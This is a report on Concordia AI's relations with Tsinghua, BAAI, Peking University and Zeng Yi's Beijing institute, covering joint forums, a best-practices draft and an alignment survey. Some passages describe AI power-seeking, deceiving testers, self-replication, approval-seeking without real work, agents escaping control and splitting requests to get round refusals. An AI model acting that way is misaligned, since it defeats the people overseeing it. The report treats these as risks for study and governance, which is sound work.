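# Concordia AI's relations with Tsinghua University, BAAI, Peking University and Zeng Yi's institute

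## What is Concordia AI, and which Chinese institutions does it work with?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, the technical and political problem of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Brian Tse is its founder and chief executive. It has no connection with Concordia University in Canada. Its partners include four institutions with much closer ties to the Chinese state than it has: Tsinghua University, mainly through its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG); the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research laboratory; Peking University; and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by the scientist Zeng Yi.

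### The organisation

In its spring 2024 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI described itself as the only certified social enterprise (a business with a social purpose) in China devoted to AI safety and governance. It said that it takes no money from any government or political group and is not affiliated with one, but that it has received consulting fees, unrelated to the report, from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It did not name the companies or give any sums. That omission matters more now than in 2024 because Concordia AI has since begun publishing risk ratings of AI models, and readers cannot tell whether any of the developers are clients.

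Tse began his career as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and has co-edited a book on AI governance published by Tongji University Press, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI. His best-documented colleague is Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees the international work. According to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from an AI governance group at Oxford, that work includes the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments. Ng also helped write the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist. Jason Zhou wrote Concordia's 2024 report with Ng and Tse, and Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the newsletter.

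Concordia AI takes no government money, but it has ties to official bodies. The profile page *Brian Tse* at GovAI, an AI policy research centre where Tse is an affiliate, lists Concordia AI's offices in Beijing and Singapore and several of Tse's advisory posts in China. Tse advises the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai holds each July with strong government backing, is listed as an AI expert at the China Association for Science and Technology's national think tank, and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) explains that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, manages the alliance. In March 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI jointly called on organisations to submit good examples of how to manage the risks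 of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Concordia AI works in three areas: advising on Chinese AI safety and governance, building a technical safety field in China, and promoting international co-operation. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum at BAAI's annual conference on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). It also organised what it calls China's first fellowship programme on the same subject. That November it attended the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. It also started an English-language newsletter, which had a little over 700 subscribers by the time of the 2024 report. More recently, it has tried to evaluate the safety of leading models independently of the companies that make them, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform.

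In July 2026 Concordia AI published a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report and, at WAIC, launched the second version of the monitoring platform. The August update, listed in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a severalfold rise in its risk indices. In October a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the local news site SFist that largely relays a Politico report, also describes meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington and an appearance at a closed conference in Berkeley. Ng said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI development if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia AI has also joined the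 Partnership on AI, an international body with more than 140 member organisations.

### The four partners

Tsinghua University set up I-AIIG in 2020 for policy research and international engagement. Its dean, Xue Lan, is a scholar of public policy, and its honorary president, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The institute is part of a public university, not a government office, but its leaders have unusually good access to government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest call Xue an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Xue also chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Abroad, Xue is known as a co-author of "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid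 Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does no technical research. It works mainly through the yearly International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance, which brings together Chinese and foreign experts, officials and executives, and which included a session on the safety of frontier AI in 2023. Elmgren and Guest recommend the institute to foreign governments only as a counterpart for international co-operation. Besides its work on safety, I-AIIG studies the growth of China's AI industry and runs innovation contests for young people on the UN's development goals. It shares several people, including Fu, with another Tsinghua body, the Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds a long-running dialogue on AI and national security with the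 Brookings Institution in Washington. An event "with Tsinghua" may therefore involve either body or another part of the university.

The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI, which builds large AI models as well as studying them. Two of its senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have voiced concern about extreme risks from AI. BAAI also runs FlagEval, a platform for testing models. Some tests in its "safety and values" category check whether a model helps with crimes or cyberattacks, while others check whether it harms the national image or slanders the Communist Party. For an outside partner, the most important thing BAAI runs is its annual conference, which Elmgren and Guest call arguably the most prestigious AI conference in China. The 2023 and 2024 conferences each included a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell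 of Berkeley.

The relevant body at Peking University is the Center for AI Safety and Governance, where Yang Yaodong works on alignment. Concordia AI lists the centre separately from the university's alignment team, the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, so here too a tie with one group should not be taken as a tie with the whole university. Peking University is a public institution, and at such universities, according to an earlier study quoted by Elmgren and Guest, the Party "exercises extensive control over university administration, staffing, and research priorities". Ng worked at Peking University with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi before joining Concordia AI, but this was in a different institute and is not evidence that Concordia AI and the university co-operate.

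Beijing-AISI is the youngest of the four. Several bodies founded it in September 2024, and the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. It has been developing a system for assessing the ethics and safety of AI, and what it calls a "Safe AI Foundation Model". Beijing-AISI is a city institute, although "AISI" usually refers to the national AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a separate network, presents itself as China's counterpart to those national institutes.

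Zeng Yi, the founding dean of Beijing-AISI, also holds several other posts. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists a professorship at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the country's main state research body), a seat on the national committee for the governance of new-generation AI, and the directorship of a Beijing laboratory on safe AI and "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people. Zeng has also briefed the UN Security Council on AI. The laboratory links two of the four partners. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* records that the Institute of Automation leads it and Peking University takes part. Because of these different roles, Zeng may attend a meeting as dean of Beijing-AISI, as an Academy professor or as a UN expert, and only attendance as dean is much evidence of what the institute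 itself is doing.

### What each side stands to gain

The most obvious reason for a small group outside the state to seek such partners is access to policymaking. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China's system of government, who supply expertise and foreign perspectives and often advise senior leaders directly. Xue's position is a clear example. Concordia AI wants to advise on Chinese AI policy, and such partners let it put its ideas to people policymakers already listen to. Elmgren and Guest similarly chose to study mostly institutions inside the government or closely linked to it, because they thought these were more likely to influence policy.

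BAAI's conference gives Concordia AI access to the people who build China's models, an audience that a group with two offices could hardly assemble alone. Discussions there can also have some influence outside the conference. Singer and colleagues found no immediate sign that China might set up a national AI safety institute until a panel at the June 2024 conference, where several Chinese speakers spoke favorably of the idea in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark.

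What Concordia AI offers these institutions in return is harder to document. The most likely benefit is foreign contacts. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions of AI. If universities and city institutes want the same, a partner that deals regularly with the UN, the safety summits and American laboratories is useful to them. This applies particularly to I-AIIG, since international engagement is half of its purpose. Concordia AI can also make Chinese work visible to people who do not read Chinese. Its publications were one of the three sets of English-language sources that Elmgren and Guest reviewed systematically, and Elmgren and Guest refer readers to its databases for the academic and commercial safety research they leave out.

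These accounts explain how influence works in China, but they do not establish why Concordia AI chose these particular partners or why the partners agreed. What Concordia AI offers them is inferred from what they appear to want. The arrangement also has a drawback. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. A partner of such institutions probably has more room to add safety to an agenda than to press for something the government does not want.

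### Four kinds of tie

Links between Concordia AI and these institutions take four forms, which differ a good deal in weight.

- **Joint organiser:** both bodies put on an event and appear as its hosts. The 2023 forum at BAAI's conference is an example.
- **Co-author:** both bodies, or named members of their staff, sign the same publication.
- **Adviser or member:** someone from one body holds a named role in the other, or people from both sit on the same committee. Shared membership of a third body is the weaker version, since a ministry or an association may have picked the members without asking either.
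- **Invited speaker:** someone from one body gives a talk or joins a panel at an event that the other has organised.

Joint organising, co-authorship and a role in the other body count as working ties because each involves a documented joint act. A speaking invitation is much weaker evidence of a tie. Tse has spoken by invitation at Tsinghua and Peking University, but Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* lists Stanford and Oxford alongside them, and nobody would infer a partnership with all four.

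Much of the record comes from Concordia AI itself, especially its newsletter. For example, when Xue Lan spoke at its forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Concordia AI supplied the summary of the main points. Outside studies are not always independent of this record. For the 2023 session on frontier AI safety at I-AIIG's forum, Elmgren and Guest cite both the official programme and Concordia AI's newsletter. They also wrote the later study with Singer, so the two studies are not independent of each other. The newsletter is probably reliable on dates, titles and the names of co-hosts, which any participant could correct in public. It is weaker evidence of how much a partner contributed or valued the result, because a small organisation has good reason to present its connections with large ones favourably.

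## Which events has Concordia AI held with these institutions?

Concordia AI has organised events with two of the four partners, BAAI and Tsinghua's I-AIIG, and has chaired a session at Tsinghua's international forum. Its known link with Peking University and Zeng Yi is looser. Peking University's Yang Yaodong and Zeng have spoken at the forum Concordia AI holds in Shanghai during WAIC.

### BAAI's conference, June 2023

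BAAI's annual conference in Beijing included a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment on 10 June 2023. Concordia AI wrote in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, that it had "co-hosted and moderated" the forum, and repeated in its 2024 report that it had been a co-host. No known BAAI statement confirms this. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023), a short briefing on the whole conference, does not mention Concordia AI. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview on a stock-trading app, lists Tse under his Chinese name, Xie Minxi, among the expected attendees but does not describe him as an organiser.

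The claim is still probably true, because Concordia AI made it publicly within a few months of the event, about a much larger institution that could easily have objected. As co-host, Concordia AI may have planned the programme, found the foreign speakers or done little beyond moderating, and its two statements don't make clear which. Finding the speakers seems the most likely contribution, given its contacts abroad. But BAAI also drew Yann LeCun of Meta and David Holz of the image-generation company Midjourney to the same conference, so it hardly needed Concordia AI to attract famous names.

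Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the forum by video link, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). He called for international norms, asked researchers to share more of what they learn about safety, and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, gave the closing talk. He said he now expected superintelligence sooner than he had before, and that he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

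The speakers included people from BAAI, Tsinghua and Peking University. Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's dean, discussed how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. Huang thought the discussion had to stay open because so little is known about building safe AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, talked with Stuart Russell of Berkeley about how an AI system's decisions could reflect everyone's interests. They also discussed how countries might agree to co-operate before a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

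It is unclear whether Concordia AI had any part in BAAI's later conferences. Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026) lists safety among the subjects of the 2026 conference, which brought together more than 200 scholars and the leaders of more than 40 AI companies, but this doesn't show that Concordia AI was still a co-host. The two are firmly documented as joint organisers for only one day, in 2023.

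### The Hong Kong sub-forum, December 2023

Six months later Concordia AI chaired a session at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which I-AIIG had organised since 2020 with support from several UN agencies. The 2023 forum was the first held in Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) joined Tsinghua as an organiser. Xue Lan spoke at the opening as a chair of the academic committee. Two I-AIIG vice deans also took part in the main programme. Liang Zheng joined a roundtable on the first day, and Xiao Qian chaired the keynote talks on the second.

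The session, "Frontier AI Safety and Governance", lasted three hours on the afternoon of 9 December. Evidence for it comes from HKUST as well as Concordia AI. HKUST's *Schedule* (2023) names Tse and Kwan Yee Ng as the chairs. The schedule dates from eight days before the event, so it records a plan, but the account Concordia AI published afterwards closely matches it.

The schedule lists the UN Development Programme as co-organiser of a parallel session on sustainable development, and Tsinghua's Institute of Education as co-organiser of one on digital humanities, but it doesn't list Concordia AI as a co-organiser. Concordia AI is also absent from HKUST's list of supporting bodies, which includes I-AIIG, the Center for International Security and Strategy and several other parts of Tsinghua. Concordia AI therefore ran one session at a conference that other institutions organised, and did not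 organise the forum jointly with Tsinghua. Its role was still much larger than a speaker's, because Tse moderated both panels and the session ended with the launch of a report that Concordia AI had written with I-AIIG and others.

Thirteen guests took part, three of them from Tsinghua, though none from I-AIIG. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China and honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the opening remarks. Zhang saw the first signs of AGI in large models, which show unexpected abilities but also make things up and break down easily. Zhang wanted technical safeguards combined with rules against misuse, and argued that solving the underlying safety problems would require a "third generation" of AI, built on new theory that makes systems robust and interpretable.

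The first half of the afternoon dealt with what scientists and developers could do. Zhou Bowen, then a professor of electrical engineering at Tsinghua, argued for governing models from training through use, because risks, including existential ones, can arise at any stage. Zhou also predicted that alignment, because it is so difficult, would come to need more computing power relative to training, and said developers should therefore spend more on it. Michael Sellitto of the American developer Anthropic explained his company's safety levels, which require stricter protections as a model becomes more dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge questioned whether developers should release the most capable models openly, though he did not think keeping them closed would guarantee safety.

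In the panel that followed, the speakers agreed that testing models for dangerous abilities is important but that existing tests are limited. Some thought that frontier AI favours attackers over defenders, so no single safeguard would be enough. Their suggestions included creating more national bodies like Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had been set up only weeks earlier.

The second half focused on governments. Chen Qi, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought that international networks of experts should keep working together from the bottom up, whatever their governments were doing. Chen and Angela Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, both argued that international governance could succeed only if politicians talked less about competition, for instance over export controls, and more about common interests. Zhang added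 that rivalry was leading countries to regulate AI too little. In contrast to some of the earlier talks, Gao Qiqi, a political scientist from Shanghai, argued that technical alignment cannot replace governance, and that outside auditors and other parties need a role in governance.

According to Concordia AI, the panel agreed that nobody could ignore the risks of frontier AI, even if those risks were speculative. The moderator works on these risks and may be inclined to hear more agreement than there was, but a recording exists, so serious distortion is unlikely.

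The forum has continued with more partners. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics has advertised a later three-day edition that it held with Tsinghua, HKUST and the National University of Singapore, again with AI safety as a main subject. It is unclear whether Concordia AI chaired anything at that edition or any other after 2023.

### The Beijing dialogue, March 2024

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names BAAI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research group FAR.AI, as the organisers of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The announcement does not mention Concordia AI, though the dialogue is easy to mistake for a Concordia AI event because BAAI was a host, Xue Lan attended and the subject was extreme risk.

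The participants included Hinton, Yao and Yoshua Bengio, along with Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI. They agreed on "red lines" under which no AI system should be able or allowed to copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists put these proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but this does not establish a government position.

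Through the dialogue, BAAI had another foreign-facing partner for safety events within a year of the 2023 forum. Tse has a personal link to the series, having taken part in the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, and signed its closing statement. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and many others also signed, and a shared signature on such a statement is not a tie between their institutions.

### Concordia AI's forums in Shanghai, 2024 to 2026

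WAIC consists of a few main sessions and more than a hundred smaller forums run by outside organizations. Concordia AI has held one of these forums in each of the past three years. Its forum is one of many there on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI counted 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The first, on 5 July 2024, is the best documented. Concordia AI (2024) summarised every talk and put the videos online. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government, gave the opening remarks, so the event had some official approval. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Yang Yaodong spoke, but nobody from BAAI was on the programme.

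Xue spoke about the tension between developing AI and governing it, which rivalry between states and the speed of the technology both make worse. To ease it, Xue proposed more money for safety research, "agile" governance that adjusts as the technology changes, self-regulation by companies and closer contact between technical experts in different countries. Afterwards Jason Zhou of Concordia AI moderated a conversation between Xue and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Both speakers acknowledged that the US and Chinese governments may have expected different things from their official dialogue on AI, and both saw value in experts talking outside official channels. Xue said that China was open to working with every country on safety, wanted a place in global discussions and would include others in its own initiatives.

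Zeng Yi also argued for red lines, and was particularly concerned about AI systems that change themselves over time. His longer-term aim was "harmonious symbiosis", a society in which people and AI adapt to each other. He also introduced the Chinese AI Safety Network. On a panel that Ng moderated, Zeng called for a central AI office at the United Nations, like the European Union's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment was more sceptical about formal agreement, and thought national leaders might not be able to agree on AI safety soon. He thought Chinese and American experts should first compare good practice, so that each country could make its own AI safer. Xue's remarks about expert contacts are closer to Sheehan's position than to Zeng's, although the two approaches are compatible.

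Zeng spoke at this forum as director of a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two months before Beijing-AISI existed. His talk is therefore not evidence that Concordia AI has co-operated with the institute.

Duan Yawen of Concordia AI moderated a panel on technical research with Yang Yaodong, deputy director of Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance, Dawn Song of Berkeley, and researchers from two Shanghai institutions. Yang's main worry was that AI systems might copy and improve themselves without human involvement. Yang, whose field is alignment methods, agreed with the other panelists that the methods of the time could not make models safe.

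Another speaker, Zhang Ya-Qin, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and is a former president of the technology company Baidu. He proposed that developers give a tenth of their research effort to safety and that countries set clear limits on how AI may be built and used. His participation widens Concordia AI's contact with Tsinghua to people who work close to industry, but it does not strengthen the tie with Xue's institute, I-AIIG.

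Concordia AI's recap of the 2025 conference, *Special Edition* (2025), does not list the forum's speakers, so the forum is less informative about the partners than a smaller workshop held on the sidelines. The workshop covered early warning and crisis co-ordination for advanced AI, or how countries might notice a dangerous situation developing and deal with it together. Concordia AI names six hosts: itself, I-AIIG, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford. Participants came from China, Europe and the Americas, and included people from companies and international organisations.

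The workshop is the clearest case of Concordia AI and I-AIIG organising an event together. It gave both of them a practical subject that Chinese and foreign experts have reason to discuss even when relations between their governments are poor. It is also one of the least transparent events, because the hosts applied the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In the available account, Concordia AI does not say how the six hosts divided the work, so any one of them may have contributed little more than its name and a few guests.

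On 19 July 2026 Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at WAIC, which President Xi Jinping attended for the first time that year. Agentic AI carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (Wang and Gao, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, counted more than 20 experts at the forum and described three themes: monitoring the risks of frontier AI, responding when agents escape control, and managing risk across countries. *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio, who warned that protective measures might not keep up with AI's growing abilities, and Tse, who wanted governance to move from seeing risks clearly to preventing them and then to agreeing on common rules.

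Xinhua also reported that Concordia AI released several pieces of work at the forum together with other institutions and companies. These included the new version of its risk monitoring platform, which by then covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, and a draft report on emergency response. Xinhua did not name the collaborators, so it is unclear from the article whether they included any of the four partners.

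The takeaways Concordia AI published afterwards feature Xue Lan and four other speakers, including Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. The subjects were models whose weights anyone can download, AI that improves itself, and global governance. Governance is Xue's usual field, but that is not enough to attribute any particular argument to Xue. Xinhua and CCTV did not mention Xue, probably because of what their reporters found newsworthy, and this is no reason to doubt that Xue was there.

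### How much repeated attendance counts for

Xue Lan has spoken at two of Concordia AI's three Shanghai forums, and possibly at all three. This is weak evidence of an institutional relationship, because Xue very often takes part in events of this kind. Between December 2023 and July 2025, Xue helped to lead the Hong Kong forum, joined the Beijing dialogue, spoke at a WAIC session that CnAISDA organised and signed the Shanghai statement. For someone already in Shanghai for WAIC, one more talk takes an hour or two. Bengio also spoke in both 2024 and 2026, and few people would call Bengio's institute in Montreal a partner of Concordia AI for that reason.

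Xue's return suggests that he considers Concordia AI a respectable host. Someone with his access to government has a reputation to protect, and would probably not return to a host whose first event had been embarrassing or politically awkward. Repeat visits also give the staff of both organisations a regular chance to meet, which may well lead to joint work, though Concordia AI and I-AIIG had already written a report together before Xue first spoke in Shanghai.

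People who speak at Concordia AI's events do not necessarily agree with it. At the 2024 forum, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, criticised basing AI governance on levels of risk and described China's approach as one based on values. Concordia AI has since put much of its effort into measuring risk. Other speakers it has invited may also disagree with its approach.

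The events also connect Concordia AI to individual speakers more than to their institutions. Zhou Bowen spoke at the Hong Kong session as a Tsinghua professor and closed the Shanghai forum seven months later as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 that laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing AI risk. If Zhou's appearances helped bring this about, they benefited the laboratory rather than Tsinghua. Zeng and Yang each have one documented talk at Concordia AI's forums, which is even weaker evidence of what Beijing-AISI or Peking University have agreed to do as institutions.

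## What have they written together?

Concordia AI has co-written a report with two parts of Tsinghua and an academic survey with researchers at Peking University, both in late 2023. The Tsinghua report is better evidence of an institutional tie, because the organisations themselves are its named authors. But it came out as a draft, and no final version seems to be public. The survey is complete and free to read, but Concordia AI contributed three people to a larger team.

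### The best-practices report

Concordia AI released the Chinese-language draft of "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety" on 9 December 2023, at the end of the session it chaired in Hong Kong. Concordia AI lists four co-authors: I-AIIG, Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI Governance Research Center, and itself. The draft covered possible best practices for frontier AI developers, along with relevant policies in China and abroad. Concordia AI hoped that institutions trying to make their models safer would use it as a reference.

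Of the two Tsinghua authors, I-AIIG studies policy and the Foundation Model Research Center is a technical group. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Huang Minlie led the relevant safety research at both the Center and Tsinghua's Conversational AI group. Advice for developers needs both policy and technical knowledge. For example, a recommendation to test models for dangerous abilities is of little use unless someone knows how to run the tests.

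Chinese developers had little guidance of this sort in 2023. *AI Safety in China #4*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that they had preferred general statements about ethics, while some leading American companies had promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, pay outsiders who found vulnerabilities and watermark AI output.

A Chinese draft standard from that October did contain exact tests, but mostly for other problems, so a model could pass them and still be very good at helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A developer would check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them had to be acceptable. It would then put 1,000 test questions to the model, which had to pass at least 90% of them. The standard listed 31 kinds of problem, including discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values".

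No list of the practices in the joint draft seems to be public either, so we can only guess at its contents from what people close to it were proposing at the time. It may include the kind of policy that Anthropic's Michael Sellitto presented at the same session. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections each level of danger requires. It then tests the model to determine its level and does not proceed if the protections for that level are not ready, so the policy depends on the tests being accurate.

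Two other candidates are registration and outside audits. In October 2023 Xue Lan and 23 co-authors released an early version of the article on extreme AI risks that later appeared in *Science*. They wanted governments to require the registration of frontier models and evaluate them for dangerous abilities, and they wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. That autumn Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, helped convene a meeting in Britain where scientists made similar proposals. The scientists proposed that developers register any model above a set level of capability, let a third party audit its safety and information security, and share their own risk assessments.

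China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, so extending these requirements to frontier risks would have been a fairly small legal step. But these proposals were addressed mainly to governments, while the joint draft was addressed mainly to developers, so they may overlap only partly.

Concordia AI probably did much of the work on the draft. It released the text, was collecting comments from experts and announced the plan for a public version. Six weeks earlier, at a Boao Forum for Asia event, it had published its own Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier models, so it had material to draw on. I-AIIG and the other two centres may have written whole chapters or done little more than comment and lend their names.

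The public version was due in 2024. It may have come out under another title, become part of another project or been dropped. In March 2024, Concordia AI and CAICT jointly called for examples of good practice, the same material that a fuller version would have needed. If the work did continue in that form, Concordia AI had replaced its university partners with one much closer to the ministry that regulates the industry.

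It is also unclear whether developers or officials used the draft. If they did, it was most plausibly through the AI Industry Alliance, which published safety commitments for companies in December 2024. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), an article on the technology site IT Home, describes the expanded version that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released in Shanghai in July 2025 with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. The additions covered international co-operation and the prevention of frontier AI risks. CAICT planned to work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice, by having them disclose what they were doing and by testing it.

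Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory thus contributed to both documents, and Tse sits on the alliance's safety committee, but this is weak evidence of influence. CAICT and the alliance had announced their own guide to aligning AI with human values in October 2023, two months before the joint draft appeared. By 2025 frontier risk was a common subject in Chinese policy discussions, and CAICT could easily have added the subject without reading the draft.

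### The alignment survey

*AI Alignment*, a long review of alignment research, first appeared on 30 October 2023. Concordia AI named Yang Yaodong of Peking University among the senior authors, along with Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, Guo Yike, provost of HKUST, and Zhu Song-Chun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also named three co-authors of its own: Tse, Duan Yawen and Kwan Yee Ng.

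The February 2024 version of the survey lists Cambridge as Duan's affiliation and none for Tse and Ng, so a reader has less reason to connect it with Concordia AI. It still counts as a working tie, but more between researchers than between two institutions.

The survey sets four objectives for an aligned system, which the authors abbreviate as RICE:

- **Robustness:** the system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions, or when someone tries to make it misbehave.
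- **Interpretability:** people can understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Controllability:** people can direct the system, correct it and stop it.
- **Ethicality:** the system respects human values and social norms.

These objectives can conflict. A system that obeys every instruction is highly controllable, but its owner could order it to do something terrible. Training it to refuse unethical orders reduces that risk, but makes it harder to correct if its ethical judgment is poor. So before training a system, a developer has to specify which forms of the four objectives it must meet, in what settings, and how to measure them. The authors call this specification "alignment requirements".

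The survey then divides alignment into two phases. Forward alignment means training a system to meet the requirements. Backward alignment means checking whether it meets them, setting rules for its development and use, and revising the requirements based on what people learn. The revised requirements guide the next round of training, and the cycle repeats until the system is aligned well enough.

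Suppose a developer requires its chatbot to refuse to help with cyberattacks. It trains the chatbot to do so, which is forward alignment. Testers then find that the chatbot still helps if the user splits the request into several harmless-looking questions. The developer changes the requirement to cover requests spread over a conversation, and trains the chatbot again. The word "backward" is a little misleading, because this checking should also happen before and during training.

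The first of forward alignment's two parts is learning from feedback. In the most common method, people compare alternative answers from a chatbot, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. Learning from feedback becomes difficult when the system is more capable than the people judging it, because they may prefer a wrong but persuasive answer and so teach the system to be persuasive.

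The second part is keeping a system aligned when conditions differ from those in training. A system whose goal is to do what people intend and one whose goal is only to win their approval may behave identically throughout training, because honest work earns approval. They behave differently later, when the second system finds a way to win approval without doing the work. A system can also change the conditions itself. For example, a recommendation service may gradually shape its users' tastes until they are easier to satisfy.

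Backward alignment also has two parts, assurance and governance. Assurance covers safety tests, deliberate attacks on a model and attempts to understand its internal workings. The authors think this cannot give full confidence, because tests leave out much of the real world's complexity, so they add governance by states, developers and third parties such as auditors. They treat the open release of highly capable models and international co-ordination as unsolved problems.

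This last part makes the survey unusually broad for a technical review. A month earlier, researchers at Tianjin University had published a survey of alignment that divided methods into "outer" and "inner" alignment. Roughly, outer alignment means giving a system the right goal, and inner alignment means making sure it adopts that goal. That division is neater for someone designing a training method, but it leaves little room for the work of regulators and auditors. The Peking University scheme is a more natural fit for an organisation like Concordia AI, which works on both policy and technical safety.

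It is unclear which passages Concordia AI's staff wrote. The governance chapter is closest to Tse and Ng's daily work, while Duan may have worked on the technical chapters. The three could equally have commented on the whole text. Their participation does not show that Concordia AI shaped the survey's main scheme.

The survey also takes extreme risks seriously, the main concern Concordia AI shares with Yang's group. It warns that advanced systems might seek power, because more resources and influence help with almost any goal. It also discusses deception, citing an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being tested and reproduce slowly during the test, which hid how fast they could multiply. The survey admits that some of these dangers are speculative, but says researchers should discuss them before it is too late. Because its authors included scientists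 as senior as Gao and Zhu, it made these worries more respectable in Chinese computer science than a report by a small social enterprise could have.

The team had produced a fourth version of the paper by February 2024. It also runs a website with tutorials and collections of papers. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *AI Alignment*, the team said it had relied mainly on academic work but had included some forum posts, and asked readers to point out mistakes and missing references. One reader called the survey a "grab bag" but liked its explanations of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

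Some of the Peking University authors later wrote about alignment without Concordia AI. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) presented a Chinese-language paper, *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, at a national conference on computational linguistics. All four of its authors, including Yang, had worked on the survey. Yang spoke at Concordia AI's Shanghai forum the same month, so the separate paper is not a sign of a quarrel. It does suggest that the Peking University team did not need Concordia AI for its technical writing.

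Concordia AI also reviews the work of the people it writes with. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, it identified 11 key Chinese research groups in frontier AI safety, including Yang's group, Huang's at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and singled out two lines of Yang's research as notable. The conflict of interest is probably minor. To qualify, a group needed a researcher among the last two or three authors (usually the people who guided the research) on at least three relevant papers in Concordia AI's dataset. Concordia AI published the dataset, so anyone can check the count. Its choice of which papers to call notable was more subjective.

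### Later publications and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

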